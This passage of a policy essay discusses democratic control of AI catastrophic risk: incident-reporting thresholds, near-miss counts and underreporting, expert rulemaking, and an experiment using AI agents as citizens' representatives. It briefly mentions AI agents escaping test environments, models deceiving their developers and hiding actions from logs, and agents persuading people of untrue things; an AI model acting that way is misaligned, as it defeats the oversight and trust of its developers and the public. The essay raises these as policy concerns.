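The threshold for reporting is high. Under California's law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). A model's deception of its developer can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside testing and significantly increases catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI says it is far from clear whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported under the California, New York or Illinois law.

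The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so a developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), one of the act's sponsors, promises an updated bill that would also make developers report near misses and give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the largest labs. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

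Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the present law because it leaves room for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms." That aim is sensible, but it requires broad incident reporting. If developers have to report a loss of control only after someone gets hurt, the state will miss many incidents that demonstrate a risk.

### What near misses reveal, and how they mislead

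A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but didn't, such as when an AI agent escapes its test environment and engineers catch it an hour later. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so they can show much sooner whether a policy is working.

Suppose there are 40 near misses a year and 1 in 4,000 becomes a catastrophe, so the yearly risk is 1 percent. A new law halves the number of near misses, which lowers the risk to 0.5 percent. As before, an undecided voter who sees only that no catastrophe has happened would need about 580 years to become 95 percent confident that the law had reduced the risk.

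Now let the voter see the number of near misses, which is 20 in the first year. If near misses happen independently of one another, the standard formula for counting rare events (the Poisson distribution) makes that number

(20/40)²⁰ × e²⁰ ≈ 460

times as likely if the law halved them as if it did nothing. The voter should be 99.8 percent confident after a single year. Real near misses come in clusters, because one software flaw can cause several, so the true figure would be lower. But the voter wouldn't have to wait for centuries.

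The calculation assumes that companies report every near miss. The table shows what could happen if, before the law, they reported only a quarter of them.

| Situation | Actual near misses | Share reported | Reported near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| The law works and companies report more | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| The law fails and companies hide more | 40 | 10% | 4 |

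If the law works, the danger halves but the published count rises by 80 percent, and an opponent could use that rise in an ad. If the law fails and companies hide more because they fear fines, the count falls by 60 percent and the incumbent can claim success. Voters who relied on the count would remove an official whose law worked and keep one whose law failed.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. Reporting an unintentional violation usually protects a pilot from penalties. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

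Auditors could help correct a count of AI near misses for underreporting. Suppose they find 50 near misses in a developer's logs, and the developer had reported 45 of them. That is a reporting rate of 90 percent, at which 18 reports would imply about 20 near misses. The correction covers only events that appear in the logs, and a model that can deceive its developer may be able to keep some of its actions out of them.

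Even an accurate count of near misses can mislead if each one becomes more likely to end in catastrophe. If 1 in 4,000 near misses becomes a catastrophe, 40 near misses a year imply an annual risk of about 1 percent. If more capable models raise those odds to 1 in 400, 20 near misses a year imply a risk of about 5 percent, five times the original risk with half as many near misses. These odds are hypothetical, because nobody knows the real ones for AI.

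The public won't see the individual reports. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law but let the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services pass them to the legislature and the governor. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it also means a governor could ignore an alarming report and lose no votes unless somebody leaked it.

### Experts who have to give reasons

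Few voters would adjust a count of near misses for changes in reporting, so an agency would normally have to do it. American agencies generally have to publish a draft of a rule, consider comments and explain the final version. If the explanation is inadequate, courts can reject the decision before its effects are known. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't just require airbags.

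The FRONTIER Act would apply this rulemaking procedure to AI. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, if the final order gave the facts and main reasons in writing. The secretary would have to consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. Because the president can fire the secretary and voters can replace the president, the secretary would answer indirectly to voters for the decision. However, the secretary may know very little about AI and may overrule someone who knows the subject well.

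In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Robert Dahl raised a deeper worry about leaving such decisions to experts, comparing nuclear strategists to the guardians who rule Plato's ideal city. Strategists may know how likely a missile is to hit its target, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how many deaths are worth risking. For AI regulators, the chance that a model causes a catastrophe is likewise a technical question, even if the answer is a guess, but technical knowledge can't settle whether faster medical research justifies a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. Yet the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk calls for that kind of weighing.

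An agency that announces a model is "safe" can hide its decision to accept a risk inside its estimate of that risk. It would be easier to hold to account if it had to publish the estimate and its reasons for accepting the risk separately. A voter who couldn't check the estimate could still object to accepting that risk in exchange for the expected benefits.

Agencies also draw on a small pool of specialists. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group joined Anthropic and another joined California's Office of Emergency Services, while a member of its advisory group joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they mean that the people who advise on AI rules may be former colleagues of those who enforce them and those who work for AI companies. A regulator's published reasons matter more when outsiders cannot easily judge its independence.

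### Better decisions, or a say regardless

People who object to rule by experts may mean that experts will choose badly or that experts have no right to make the choice. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate these claims in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They discuss who should decide which values AI systems follow, but the distinction is just as useful for legislation.

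One argument that public control gives better decisions is that people know what is good for them. Another uses Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each of 101 voters has a 55 percent chance of picking the correct answer, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 voters, it is right 99.9 percent of the time. But if each voter has a 45 percent chance, the majority of 101 is right 16 percent of the time, and a bigger electorate does worse.

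Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions. Millions of people hear the same few warnings and reassurances about AI, so their judgments are far from independent. Experts can also vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. And the theorem requires a correct answer, which may not exist when the question is how much risk to accept.

Voters' failure to reward disaster preparedness is evidence against the idea that public control gives better decisions, but not against the claim that people are owed a say, which doesn't depend on their choosing well. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising basis for that claim is the wrongness of coercion. They imagine an AI assistant that won't buy meat because its designers disapprove of it. If everyone had to shop through that assistant, the designers would be imposing their values on its users, but users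 who could easily switch to another assistant or walk to a shop would not be coerced.

The argument is fairly weak for a single chatbot, because users can switch to another. It is much stronger for catastrophic risk, because people can't opt out of the risks that AI companies take, and a patient who wants faster medical research can't opt out of a national slowdown. Both the people exposed to the risk and the patient have a claim to be heard, even if a panel of experts would decide more wisely.

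It is harder to say what would satisfy the claim. Any voting or discussion procedure has rules that some people could reasonably reject. Principles everyone can agree on, such as that AI shouldn't kill people, may also be too vague to govern anything. Steingrüber and Baum favor some mixture of expert judgment and public participation, at least in some settings, but leave open how to combine them.

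### Citizens' assemblies and an experiment with 746 people

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl suggested having about a thousand randomly chosen citizens study an issue for perhaps a year and then announce their conclusions. Citizens' assemblies do this on a smaller scale. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI policy.

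Small citizens' juries have shown that people without technical training can handle a technical trade-off. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) asked two juries in England, 36 people in all, to choose between more accurate AI systems and ones that could explain their decisions. Jurors mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice. These preferences are sensible, but the juries didn't consider any trade-off involving a small chance of catastrophe.

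An assembly also informs only the people in it. Cristina Lafont argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that asking everyone else to accept an assembly's conclusions demands blind deference, which is what critics dislike about rule by experts. Voters can't remove the assembly's randomly chosen members, but they can remove the official who convened it and who decides who briefs it and whether to take its advice. If the assembly publishes its recommendations, voters can compare them with how the official later voted.

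In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, an experiment on whether AI could bring far more people into such discussions. They recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and kept the 746 who passed an attention check. Participants helped divide a budget among four priorities within an AI safety topic. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

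Each participant went through three procedures in random order:

- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- With a representative, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued on that person's behalf with other agents.
- With a single AI, one system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget, also using four mock interviews with invented people.

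Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. They considered direct discussion and the representative about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI.

Anthis and colleagues report that the representative closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure matches only the most favorable of their three satisfaction measures. Their effect sizes imply about 58 percent when participants compared the procedures directly and 40 percent for ratings given during the discussions.

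Participants also revised their own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after using a representative. They may have learned something, but the experiment had no group that simply answered the question twice, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency. The AI agents may also have persuaded people of things that weren't true.

Anthis and colleagues found another problem when they ran 5,947 discussions among AI agents representing invented people. Agents told to write longer messages or cooperate less pulled the final budget closer to the wishes of the people they represented. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. In a real system, a citizen's influence could depend on knowing the right instructions or on which company's model spoke for them. Eighty percent of the human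 participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

The experiment is better evidence that people value having a say than that their input improves policy. Participants preferred speaking for themselves, but the study did not measure the quality of the resulting budgets. No participant discussed anything with another human. Participants also divided money only among priorities within an AI topic, so they never had to choose between AI safety and lower power bills or better schools, as an elected official does.

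Voters could still remove an official who used such a system. To judge whether the official deserved removal, they would need to see what the AI representatives said on their behalf, who wrote the AI representatives' instructions, and what the official did with the result.
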